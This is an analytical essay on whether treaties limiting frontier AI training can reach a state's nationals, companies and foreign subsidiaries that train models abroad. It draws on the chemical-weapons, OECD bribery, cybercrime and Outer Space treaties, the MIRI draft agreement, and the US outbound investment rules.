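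The 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covers companies in a separate article. Article 2 requires each party to make legal persons liable for bribing foreign officials, "in accordance with its legal principles". If a party's legal system does not impose criminal responsibility on companies, Article 3 requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive non-criminal sanctions" instead, including fines. Countries that do not convict companies can therefore comply without introducing criminal liability for them, but they cannot exempt companies from sanctions.

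Article 4 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires every party to cover bribery committed wholly or partly on its territory. A party that already has jurisdiction to prosecute its nationals for offences abroad must extend that jurisdiction to foreign bribery "according to the same principles". A party without such jurisdiction has no duty under this rule, but Article 4 also requires each party to review whether its basis for jurisdiction is effective and to correct it if not.

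The official commentaries to the convention explain that a party's own principles may include double criminality. Bribery meets that condition if it is unlawful where it took place, even under a different criminal statute. For countries that prosecute their nationals for only some offences committed abroad, "the same principles" also covers the reasons for that selection. The duty therefore varies from country to country.

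That flexibility does little harm in bribery cases, because nearly every country forbids people to bribe its officials. But an unlicensed training run is legal wherever no statute forbids it. Suppose country A normally prosecutes its citizens for acts abroad only if the act was also a crime there. Under a clause copied from Article 4, A would not have to prosecute a citizen who took part in a run in country B if B had not banned such runs. Company liability would not solve this problem either, because the convention doesn't specify whether "nationals" includes companies, and A's duty to make companies liable at home doesn't determine when they are liable for acts abroad.

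A country can do more than Article 4 requires. When the United States implemented the convention in 1998, Congress extended the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act to bribery that American citizens and companies commit entirely outside the country.

Article 22 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, requires each party to establish jurisdiction over offences such as hacking when one of its nationals commits them abroad, but only if the act is punishable where it took place or happened outside every state's territory. A party may opt out of this rule by making a reservation, a formal statement that excludes or changes a treaty rule for that party.

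Article 22 requires a party to have jurisdiction to try a suspect if it refuses to extradite him solely because he is its national. This rule applies to the more serious offences that qualify for extradition, and parties cannot opt out of it. A similar rule would do little in an AI treaty, because B would have no reason to request the extradition of someone whose conduct was lawful there.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, lets each party decide whether to cover offences by its nationals abroad. Article 22 requires parties to establish jurisdiction over offences on their territory, ships and aircraft, but provides only that a party "may also" do so for offences by its nationals abroad. The article does not require double criminality, though a party may add that condition. As in the Budapest Convention, a party that refuses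 to extradite its own national must be able to prosecute. Both conventions also require parties to make companies liable for the offences covered, but neither has a separate rule on how far that liability must reach abroad.

### How a launch licence follows a company abroad

The weapons and crime treaties mainly require parties to forbid certain conduct. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is closer to a licensing rule for AI. It makes each party internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". This rule is demanding, because states are not usually responsible for everything that private companies do, and it gives governments their own reason to license private rockets.

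The treaty defines neither "national activities" nor "the appropriate State Party", so each party has had to decide which launches to license. Britain's Outer Space Act 1986 covered British nationals and companies both in the United Kingdom and abroad. In the United States, section 50904 of Title 51 of the federal code requires a licence for anyone who launches from American territory and for American citizens who launch from other countries. The statute counts companies organised under American law as citizens.

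For example, Rocket Lab, an American company, launches its Electron rocket under an American licence from the Mahia Peninsula, on New Zealand's North Island.

1. The company determines whether the law covers it. Because an American state's law created it, it counts as an American citizen and needs a licence even if the rocket never crosses American territory.
2. It applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which handles launch licences for the Department of Transportation. The FAA considers public safety, the safety of property, national security and foreign policy. The statute sets a limit of 180 days for the decision once the agency has accepted an application.
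3. It buys insurance, or proves that it could pay, for injuries and damage to others up to the maximum probable loss that the government calculates. The United States has a direct interest in this, since the Outer Space Treaty can make it liable for damage from a launch that it carries out or procures.
4. It accepts supervision. The company must let government observers into the launch site and into the plants where its contractors build the vehicle. In New Zealand, American observers have no power to force their way in, but the FAA can suspend the licence if the company refuses to admit them.
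5. If the company launches without a licence or breaks its terms, it faces civil penalties in the United States, where it has offices and assets.

New Zealand has had its own launch statute since 2017, so the company needs New Zealand's approval as well as the American licence. The company would need the American licence even in a country with no launch law.

The statute also counts a foreign-incorporated company as an American citizen if Americans hold the controlling interest in it, but it applies different licensing rules to such a company. A launch from another country's territory needs an American licence only if that country has agreed that the United States has jurisdiction over the launch. A launch from the high seas needs one unless an agreement gives jurisdiction to a foreign government. Congress thus used ownership as a ground for jurisdiction but gave priority to the state where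 the launch takes place.

A training licence could follow the same steps, but a training run would be harder to detect than a rocket launch, because a company can train a model in a rented building without attracting attention. Continuing supervision would also be harder, because the regulator would need records of the computation, and B might forbid the data centre to release them. An AI treaty would also need a rule like Article VI to make A responsible for its companies' runs.

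### A licence to help a foreign project

The United States regulates assistance to foreign nuclear programmes under Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule is based on section 57 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which forbids any person to take part "directly or indirectly" in producing special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) outside the United States without authorisation. The rule is national policy, and no treaty requires it in this form.

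The Department of Energy gives a general authorisation for less sensitive help, such as much of the work on civilian power reactors, to countries on a published list. The person giving the help reports it to the department but does not have to wait for an individual decision. Help to countries not on the list generally needs a specific authorisation, as does help to any country with sensitive technology, such as uranium enrichment. The rule applies to individuals and companies, and also covers work by subsidiaries and contractors that an American company directs or controls.

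Giving the help is itself the offence, even if the foreign project is legal. In 2017, an American court sentenced Szuhsiung Ho, a US citizen, to two years in prison for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese state-owned nuclear company without authorisation. The company was allowed to build reactors in China, but this was not a defence.

An AI version could list the countries that have joined the treaty and that license training runs. Citizens and companies of A could work in those countries under a general authorisation but would need individual permission to work anywhere else. Unlike the chemical weapons rule on Schedule 1 substances, this would let the government allow harmless projects in countries outside the treaty.

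The main difficulty is deciding what counts as help. Nuclear assistance is a fairly narrow field, while AI engineers publish papers, contribute to shared software and change employers often. A ban on any indirect help with a foreign training run could cover ordinary research, so the rule would have to name the tasks that need permission, such as designing or operating a run above the treaty's threshold.

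### The clauses compared

The table shows the results of the four tests for each instrument. A "no" in the last column means that the treaty itself sets no condition of double criminality, though a party might add one in its own law.

| Instrument | Must parties cover nationals abroad? | Companies abroad | Crimes or licensing | Must the act be unlawful there too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Yes | Not required | Crimes | No |
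| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Not in the text; review conferences call for it | Included in the call | Prohibitions; the text sets no penalties | No |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Article III | Yes, once in force | Not required | Prohibitions, with criminal or other penalties | No |
| Mine Ban Convention, Article 9 | No, in the ICRC's reading | Not required; the ICRC's model law covers them | Mainly crimes | No |
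| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, Articles 2 and 4 | Only if the party already prosecutes nationals for offences abroad | Liability required; reach abroad depends on national law | Crimes, with other sanctions for companies where necessary | Depends on national law |
| Budapest Convention, Article 22 | Yes, but parties may opt out | Liability required; no separate rule on reach abroad | Crimes | Yes, except outside every state's territory |
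| UN cybercrime convention, Article 22 | Optional | Liability required; no separate rule on reach abroad | Crimes | No |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI, with US launch law | The treaty requires supervision of "national activities"; US law covers citizens abroad | US law covers American companies | Licensing | No |
| US nuclear assistance rule, Part 810 | No treaty duty; US law covers them | Covered | Licensing | No |

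### Which precedent fits which case

The test-ban clause is the best treaty model for the citizen of A who works for a laboratory in B. It is mandatory, covers individuals, allows penalties other than imprisonment and applies even if the activity is legal in B. But it works only if the treaty prohibits the unlicensed run itself and the statute makes participation an offence. Part 810 is a useful model for that offence because it covers the citizen's contribution, whether or not the foreign laboratory has broken A's law.

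A licence modelled on the American launch licence would cover the company from A that rents a data centre in B, because it would require the company, as A's national, to seek approval before it acts. The nationality clauses in the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties would not oblige A to cover this company's conduct abroad. The clause in the Budapest Convention would not either, because the run is lawful in B.

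No treaty in the table explicitly requires a state to cover a foreign subsidiary. The US launch statute comes closest by counting foreign companies under American control as citizens, but it normally leaves regulation to the country where the launch takes place. If B has declined to join the AI treaty, leaving regulation to B would mean the run is unregulated. Part 810 is a better precedent because A can require the parent to get permission before it supplies staff, software or direction to the subsidiary. A subsidiary with its own money and engineers could still train a model without the parent's help.

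The weapons treaties' bans on transfer are more useful than any nationality clause for dealing with a foreign company that sells access in A. The ICRC's model law on mines forbids anyone to transfer a mine and defines transfer to include moving it into the country. Under such a law, a foreign seller who ships mines into A commits an offence partly on A's territory. An AI treaty could likewise forbid the supply of models from unlicensed runs, but the word "transfer" may be too narrow. A company can serve users in A from computers in B without sending them the model, so the ban would have to cover access as well.

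None of these clauses covers the foreign company that sells nothing in A. The closest precedent is United Nations Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to pass laws that stop private persons and groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. As the CTBTO explains, the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, so it binds all member states, including those that never joined the weapons treaties. A similar resolution on AI could oblige B to regulate the company, so A would not have to claim jurisdiction over it. But any permanent member of the Council could veto the resolution, including the United States and China, which host many of the leading developers.

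In most of these cases the actor is a company, and deleting "natural" from a clause written for individuals would not be enough to cover companies, because states use different tests for a company's nationality. Some use the place where the company was incorporated, others use the location of its head office, and under a few laws its ownership also matters. Two parties could therefore both claim the same company, or each could treat it as the other's.

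A company also acts only through people, so the law must specify whose acts count as the company's. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention makes a company liable for offences that someone in a leading position commits for its benefit, and for offences by other staff that a lack of supervision made possible. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention has no such rule because its requirement to cover acts abroad applies only to individuals.

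Punishing individuals is also a poor way to stop a company's project. Suppose a company from country A staffs its data centre in country B entirely with citizens of B. If the treaty's clause covers only natural persons who are A's nationals, A has no duty to punish anyone at the site. A ban on assistance, like the one in the chemical weapons treaty, could still cover executives in A who ordered the run. But if the decision-makers are also foreigners who work in B, A would need a rule that binds the company itself.

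## Do the AI treaties drafted so far reach nationals and firms abroad?

Neither the first signed AI treaty nor the most complete draft of a treaty on frontier training has a clause on nationals or companies abroad. The draft obliges each party to stop training by any entity "within its jurisdiction". It is debatable whether those words cover a company from State A that trains a model in State B.

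### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

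Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention sets its scope by type of actor, not by place. A party must apply the convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private companies acting for them. It must also address the risks from other private AI activity, but it can do so through the convention's own rules or through other measures. A separate clause, standard in treaties, lets each signatory specify which of its territories the convention covers, such as overseas dependencies. A party could therefore comply without regulating its companies in other countries.

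The convention would usually not cover a model's main training run, whether at home or abroad. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and a laboratory normally finishes the main training run before anyone else can use the model. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

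### The wording of the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, expects that superintelligence built with present methods would end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban would have ruled out training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

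The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It puts a 15-member council in charge instead of the two leading powers, but its clauses on reach are nearly the same. Its introduction says the writers are "not well-versed in international law", so a missing clause may be an oversight.

The table lists the articles of the MIRI draft whose wording limits whom or what they cover.

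| Article | What it requires or allows | Words that fix its reach |
|---|---|---|
| I | Parties prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence | "within their borders and jurisdictions" |
| IV | Parties ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and report runs above 10²² | "any entity within its jurisdiction" |
| V | Parties move large clusters of AI chips into declared facilities | "within their jurisdiction" |
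| VI | Parties normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders | "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State" |
| VIII | Parties prohibit banned research and do not assist it | "any entity within its jurisdiction" for the prohibition; no limit for assistance |
| IX | Parties keep track of researchers and penalise violations | "domestic researchers and organizations" |
| X | Parties admit inspectors to suspected sites | "a given Party's territory" |
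| XII | Parties may act against developers of superintelligence | "whether a Party or a non-Party" |

No article of the draft mentions nationality, foreign subsidiaries or companies that train AI abroad. The commentary cites the 1998 US statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for restricting private industry, but the draft does not copy that statute's rule on citizens abroad.

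Article VIII comes closest to covering work that crosses borders. It forbids parties to assist banned research, including by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it. Scher and colleagues explain the long list with an example in which a company in one jurisdiction hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. They want each state to be responsible for the part it can stop, so the state where the company is located would have to stop the company's funding and supervision, wherever the computing happens.

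The clause is weaker than this explanation. It binds "Parties", so A's government could argue that it is not assisting anything when a private company pays for research in B. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids that argument by requiring parties to extend the ban on assistance to persons and companies. Article VIII also covers only research, such as work on better training methods or more efficient chips. A company could break the limit in Article IV by training a larger model with known methods, without doing any banned research, and Article IV does not ban assistance.

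Article IX requires each party to have an agency that stays in contact with "domestic researchers and organizations" in fields close to the banned research and can penalise them. "Domestic" could mean residents of A or nationals of A, and the draft does not specify which. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* describes the agency's task as enforcing compliance "within its jurisdiction", which doesn't settle the question either.

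Article IX also lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers, and the researcher's "home state" may oversee the interview. The phrase suggests a tie that continues after the researcher moves abroad, but the draft attaches no legal duty to it. Officials may monitor former researchers' employment, and the companion version adds their "whereabouts". That would help A notice that an engineer has left for B, but it would not give A a reason to stop her. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff in total, so such monitoring might be feasible.

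A footnote to the same article raises the bolder possibility that the parties could treat deliberately seeking to develop superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court can try citizens of its member states for such crimes wherever they commit them, so this would be another route to jurisdiction based on nationality. But neither the United States nor China has joined the court. A criminal court would probably also require proof of the researcher's intent, whereas Article II presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence.

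Article XII has the widest reach. If there is credible evidence that any state "or other actor" is trying to develop superintelligence, a party may respond with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, it may use cyber operations or military force against the facilities. These measures don't apply A's law to a company in B, and A has no duty to take them. Article I does require parties to assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable measures against non-parties. As MIRI points out, it does not oblige them to enforce the ban on non-signatories, so a party can comply by not interfering.

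### A proposal that follows the company

Belfield (2024) uses wider wording in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, asking how a government can ensure the safety of frontier systems trained in its territory "or by companies headquartered in its territory". A rule in those terms would cover A's company when it rents a data centre in B. But the phrase introduces a discussion of national regulation and is not a draft clause. Elsewhere he writes only about assuring a government about training runs within its territory.

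Belfield also describes duties on American companies to tell their government about frontier training runs and about large foreign cloud jobs in data centres they own. The second duty applies because an American company owns the computers, whoever the customer is. The American policy he was building on ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind it.

A headquarters rule works best when few companies can do the regulated activity. Belfield expects that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, but he is considering training runs of around 10²⁶ FLOP. The MIRI limit is a hundred times lower, and Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. That limit would therefore cover more companies, probably with headquarters in more countries.

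### The gap argument

The case that the MIRI wording leaves a gap runs as follows.

1. Article IV limits each party's duty to entities "within its jurisdiction".
2. A government can reasonably read those words as covering only entities that train in its territory.
3. No other article clearly obliges it to cover its nationals and companies elsewhere.
4. A parliament with that choice will often legislate only for its own territory, and a court may read an unclear statute in the same way.
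5. At least one country outside the agreement will have the chips and the electricity for a run above the limit, and will allow it.

If all of this is true, A can comply fully with the agreement while a company it could have regulated trains a banned model in B.

The first and third steps follow from the text. Some parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention passed the ban without the rule on nationals abroad that the convention requires, which supports the fourth step. The disputed steps are the reading of "jurisdiction" and the existence of a country like B.

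The gap could also damage the agreement as a whole. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks that if a non-signatory had a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories, this could count as the kind of fundamental change that lets a state leave a treaty. If companies from the signatory states brought their engineers and methods to B, they would help give it that chance.

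### The five cases under the draft

A citizen of A who works for a laboratory in B is probably free to keep working there. Even if "entity" includes individuals and "jurisdiction" includes citizens abroad, Article IV applies to those who conduct a training run, and the laboratory conducts it while the citizen only takes part. If the project involved banned research, her work would fit Article VIII's list of forbidden assistance well, but that clause applies to governments.

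The reading of "jurisdiction" matters most when a company from A rents a data centre in B. If its staff control the run from A, even a narrow reading may cover the company, but if it moves those staff to B, only the wide reading does.

The wide reading would also require A to stop its company from conducting any run above 10²² FLOP in B unless B cooperated. Under Article IV, American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present at the training facility before they approve such a run, and B has no duty to admit them. The companion version is more lenient. It requires a report and supervised access to the data, and the run counts as approved if the supervising agency does not respond within 30 days, so A's company could in principle get permission for a medium-sized run in B.

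If a company from country A incorporates a subsidiary in country B, the subsidiary falls within A's jurisdiction only if ownership is enough, and the draft has no provision making it enough. Article VI is more useful. Under it, requests to ship AI chips to a non-party or to an entity outside a party's territory are normally refused, with no exception for subsidiaries.

The draft has no rule for the company of B that sells access in A. It controls training, research and chips, but it does not forbid anyone to import or use a model that a foreign developer trained above the limit. The commentary considers restrictions in the opposite direction, with parties stopping people in non-party states from renting chips or using models over the internet. A rule on foreign suppliers would have to come from A's own law.

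If B's company sells nothing in A, the parties can withhold chips from it, monitor it and ultimately act against it under Article XII. The draft encourages but does not require the parties to cooperate in detecting dangerous work in non-party states.

### Does "jurisdiction" already include nationals?

Defenders of the draft can answer that it needs no nationality clause. Nationality is a recognised ground of jurisdiction, so on their argument a company incorporated in A is within A's jurisdiction wherever it trains its models. The text gives this some support. Article IV refers to entities rather than places, and Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions", where "jurisdictions" would add little if it meant the same as "borders". The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also requires interpreters to consider a treaty's purpose, which here is to prevent superintelligence anywhere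 on earth.

Other passages support the narrow reading. Article I refers to development "by and within non-Party states and jurisdictions", where a jurisdiction is a place. The example of the company, the employee and the chips uses the word in the same way. "Borders and jurisdictions" could be worded that way just to include ships, military bases and occupied land. Comparable treaties also support the narrow reading. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties name nationals in a separate clause, which would be unnecessary if "jurisdiction" covered them automatically.

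The duty "to not permit" a run is also hard to apply abroad. A government can hardly be said to permit what it has no power to stop, and A's police cannot enter B. A could say that it tolerated the run only as it tolerates everything else that is lawful in other countries. Its critics would answer that A could have threatened the company's directors and assets at home. Both positions are defensible, so A would have a plausible answer to an accusation of breach.

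The wide reading is harder to rely on because of how the disagreement would be settled. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council decides whether a party has violated the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and its decisions generally require consensus. If an American company trained a model in B and the United States read "jurisdiction" narrowly, the council could probably not find a violation without US agreement. In the companion version, a majority of the 15 members could find one.

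The wide reading is therefore plausible for companies and weaker for individual citizens. A parliament that wants to legislate for nationals abroad can rely on it, since general international law allows such laws anyway, but it is a poor basis for criticizing a parliament that has not done so.

### Would universal membership close the gap?

If every country that could host a large training run joined the agreement, each would ban such runs on its own territory. A company would then face the same rule abroad as at home, and its home country would not need to apply its own ban abroad. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states through security benefits, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. Finke also thinks it likely that all states able to host frontier development would sign, because the signatories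 would press them to.

Finke nevertheless bases his analysis on a less favourable case, in which the NATO members and China have joined but some states with a smaller but real capability have not. The MIRI draft's chip embargo and protective actions also address states that do not join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would hold only until the next most advanced actor caught up, probably within a couple of years. Companies that took their expertise to a country outside the agreement could shorten that time.

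Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, may be unable to join an AI treaty even if it is willing. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The MIRI commentary proposes a similar arrangement for AI. This could provide for inspections, but Taiwan would still have to pass its own law on companies.

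A country can also join a treaty without passing a law to implement it. Some parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have still not reported an implementing law. If B joins the AI agreement but never legislates, B has broken its promise, but a company can still legally conduct the training run there. A's rule on its own nationals would then be the only law that applies to them.

Members can also leave. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing state must give up its large chip clusters. Finke recommends only four months' notice, partly because a developer has built a frontier data centre in about that time. If a company of A was training lawfully in B while B was a member, its legal position would have to be settled again on the day B left.

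### Can chip controls do the work instead?

Even if B's law allows it, a company cannot train a frontier model there without chips. Article VI would let the parties control where new AI chips go, which is realistic because so few companies can produce them. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Belfield proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. If such controls worked perfectly, a rule on nationals abroad would rarely matter.

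The MIRI draft allows people in non-party states to use chips in a party's territory over the internet. Renting chips this way does not defeat the scheme, because the chips remain under monitoring and cannot run a prohibited training job unnoticed.

The weak point is hardware that is already in B. Article V obliges parties to gather their large clusters into declared facilities, but a non-party has no such duty. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster equivalent to 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. They price sixteen of these chips at roughly $500,000 in 2025, which implies about $31 million for the whole cluster, an amount many companies could afford. They also think that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls, so some chips would get past an embargo on B.

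Progress in software weakens chip controls over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a laboratory would need about one twenty-seventh of the hardware after three years. The draft's research bans are meant to halt this trend, but they too apply only to entities within a party's jurisdiction. Belfield concedes that his scenarios would be much less persuasive if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for huge data centres.

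An embargo on chips also doesn't stop people from taking their expertise abroad. An engineer from A breaks no rule in Article VI by joining a laboratory in B that bought its chips years ago, and the laboratory may need her knowledge more than another shipment of chips.

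## When is training abroad the act of a state's own company?

A statute that covers A's "nationals" abroad binds a company only if the company counts as a national of A. A person's nationality is usually documented, but a company's is harder to determine because states apply different tests and a company can own other companies in a dozen countries.

### Incorporation, seat and control

The United States and Britain use the incorporation test, under which a company belongs to the state whose law created it. The test is easy to apply because the answer can normally be checked in the company register. Several continental European countries have traditionally used the seat of management instead, so a company belongs to the state from which its managers run it. The control test gives a company the nationality of its owners. States have mostly reserved it for special purposes, such as war. In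 1916 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an English company could count as an enemy because Germans owned nearly all its shares and its directors lived in Germany.

The leading international judgment on the nationality of companies is *Barcelona Traction*, decided by the International Court of Justice in 1970. The Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company was formed in Toronto in 1911, and its subsidiaries supplied electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its Spanish business later passed to new owners. Belgium sued Spain, arguing that Belgians owned most of the shares. The Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. It held that the right to complain about an injury to a company belongs to the state under whose law the company was formed and where it has its registered office, in this case Canada. The shareholders' state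 could claim instead only in special circumstances, for example if the company had ceased to exist. The Court reasoned that otherwise competing claims by several states over one injury could create "an atmosphere of confusion and insecurity".

The Court decided which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf. It did not decide which state may regulate the company, though lawyers sometimes cite the judgment as if it had. It also acknowledged that some states look for links beyond incorporation, such as the seat of management or ownership. But its reasoning applies fairly well to regulation. A subsidiary in State B exists because B's law created it as a person distinct from its shareholders, and if every shareholder's government could also claim it as a national, large companies would have many nationalities. A foreign subsidiary therefore normally counts as a national of its host state.

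The International Law Commission added an exception for shell companies in its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection, the right of a state to bring claims for its nationals. Under this exception, a company belongs to another state only if foreigners control it, it has no substantial business where it was formed, and its management and financial control are both based in that other state.

The company from State A that rents a data centre in B is still A's company under both the incorporation test and the seat test. Opening a branch in B doesn't change this, since a branch is part of the same legal person. The seat test could give a different answer if the managers moved to B along with the training run, and so could the control test if most of the shareholders were foreign.

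The tests give different results for the subsidiary in B. Under the incorporation test, it is B's national. Under the seat test, it is also B's national if it has its own managers there, but it might be A's if the parent's head office makes every decision. Under the control test, it is A's national in either case. The Commission's exception would seldom help A, because a subsidiary that operates a large data centre has substantial business in B. The exception might apply to a subsidiary that has no staff and only signs the contract for rented computers.

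### Binding the subsidiary itself

State A could avoid the question by writing its statute to cover any company that its nationals own or control. US sanctions on Cuba do this, and so did the 1982 US controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

The district court in The Hague refused to apply the 1982 American controls to Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company. Sensor had agreed to supply a French buyer with geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union, but refused to deliver them because of the American ban. The court ordered delivery. Sensor was a Dutch company under Dutch law, so the United States could not rely on nationality, and the court found no other ground of jurisdiction that justified the ban.

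The American Law Institute's 1987 restatement took a similar position. A state may not ordinarily regulate a foreign company just because the state's nationals own it, but it may do so in exceptional cases. The relevant factors include whether the rule serves a major national interest, whether it can work only if it covers foreign subsidiaries, and whether it conflicts with the host state's law or policy. An AI treaty would give A a respectable argument on the first two factors. The third would depend on B. If B had never legislated on training runs, the conflict would be slight, but if B had set out to attract laboratories, A would be working directly against B's policy.

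US sanctions on Iran avoid part of this difficulty. Since 2012, US law has forbidden foreign subsidiaries of US companies to do most business with Iran, but it penalizes the US parent for violations.

### Making the parent answerable

The most detailed current example of parent-company responsibility is the US outbound investment rule (31 CFR Part 850), in force since 2 January 2025. It restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. The rule uses training compute to decide which investments are allowed, though it does not regulate training runs themselves, and it sets out how to treat subsidiaries.

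The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) restricts American investment in Chinese AI developers based partly on how much computation they use to train their models. Americans may not invest in a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Below those limits but above 10²³ operations, they may invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. The rule also bars investment in developers of models intended for military use, regardless of computation. By computation alone, an investment in the developer of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would require notification.

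The duties in Part 850 bind every "U.S. person", meaning citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A foreign subsidiary is not a U.S. person. If its parent is one, the subsidiary is a "controlled foreign entity" and the duty falls on the parent.

Suppose a US company holds 60 per cent of the votes in a Singapore company, and the Singapore company wants to buy shares in a private Chinese laboratory that has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The US company could not make this purchase itself, so it must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent its subsidiary from making it. The Singapore company would break no American rule by buying the shares, but the Treasury would then examine what the parent had done beforehand, including any compliance agreement with the subsidiary, the parent's use of its votes,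 staff training, internal controls and audits. If the model had taken 5 × 10²⁴ operations and had no suspect purpose, the parent could let the purchase go ahead but would have to report it.

A company is an entity's parent if it holds more than 50 per cent of the votes, either of the shareholders or on the board. It is also a parent if it is the entity's general partner or, for a fund, the investment adviser. In a chain of companies, a parent is treated as holding everything its subsidiary holds. If the US company holds 60 per cent of one company, which holds 60 per cent of another, it is the parent of both, although its economic share in the second is only 36 per cent. A company that owns exactly half of a joint venture is not its parent, so a training statute that copied this test would not cover a laboratory owned equally by two companies from A.

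The first penalty under Part 850 concerned a subsidiary's investment. On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund that the US company Amidi controlled invested about $92,000 in Noematrix, a Shanghai developer of AI for robots. The investment seems to have been lawful, but nobody reported it. The Treasury fined Amidi $200,000 in July 2026 and announced the fine in October, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program*. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* warns that parent companies will be held responsible even for deals they neither authorised nor knew about. That may be right, but this case doesn't establish it, because the Treasury has not published what Amidi knew.

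The same method would work for training. A's statute could require a parent to take all reasonable steps to prevent any controlled foreign company from conducting a training run that would be illegal if the parent conducted it. A would be regulating its own national, and the parent can usually comply because it appoints the subsidiary's board and pays for its computers. The method is weak when the parent controls the subsidiary but doesn't know what it is doing. The subsidiary's researchers could exceed a compute threshold before anyone at head office noticed, and the reasonable steps standard might then excuse the parent.

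Part 850 would treat an American company's own training in China inconsistently. It would generally prohibit the company from founding a Chinese subsidiary to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. If the company instead rented computers in China and did the training itself, the rule would probably not apply, because no Chinese person or entity would be developing the model. An implementing statute would have to cover both arrangements.

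### The 2025 act and the 2026 proposal

Part 850 began as an executive measure. Congress gave it a statutory basis on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed regulations under the act, which would form a separate Part 851. The act calls for final rules by 13 March 2027, according to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). Part 850 remains in force until then.

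The proposal would abolish the compute thresholds. Americans could not invest in a covered developer of any AI system, whatever its size or purpose, subject to exceptions such as publicly traded shares. The text calls these systems "super intelligence" only because an executive order of September 2026 requires agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes the Treasury's reason for the change, that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". An investment rule that covers too much does limited harm, since the result is some lost business in a few countries. But a treaty that licensed training runs could not drop its threshold without requiring licenses for nearly all machine learning.

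The proposal would give more weight to control. A company would count as Chinese if a Chinese person had the power to direct its management, by votes, contract or otherwise. It would also count if it did its main business in China or its managers directed it from there, so a developer could not escape the rule simply by reincorporating in Singapore. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) adds that the restrictions would extend to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under its former government.

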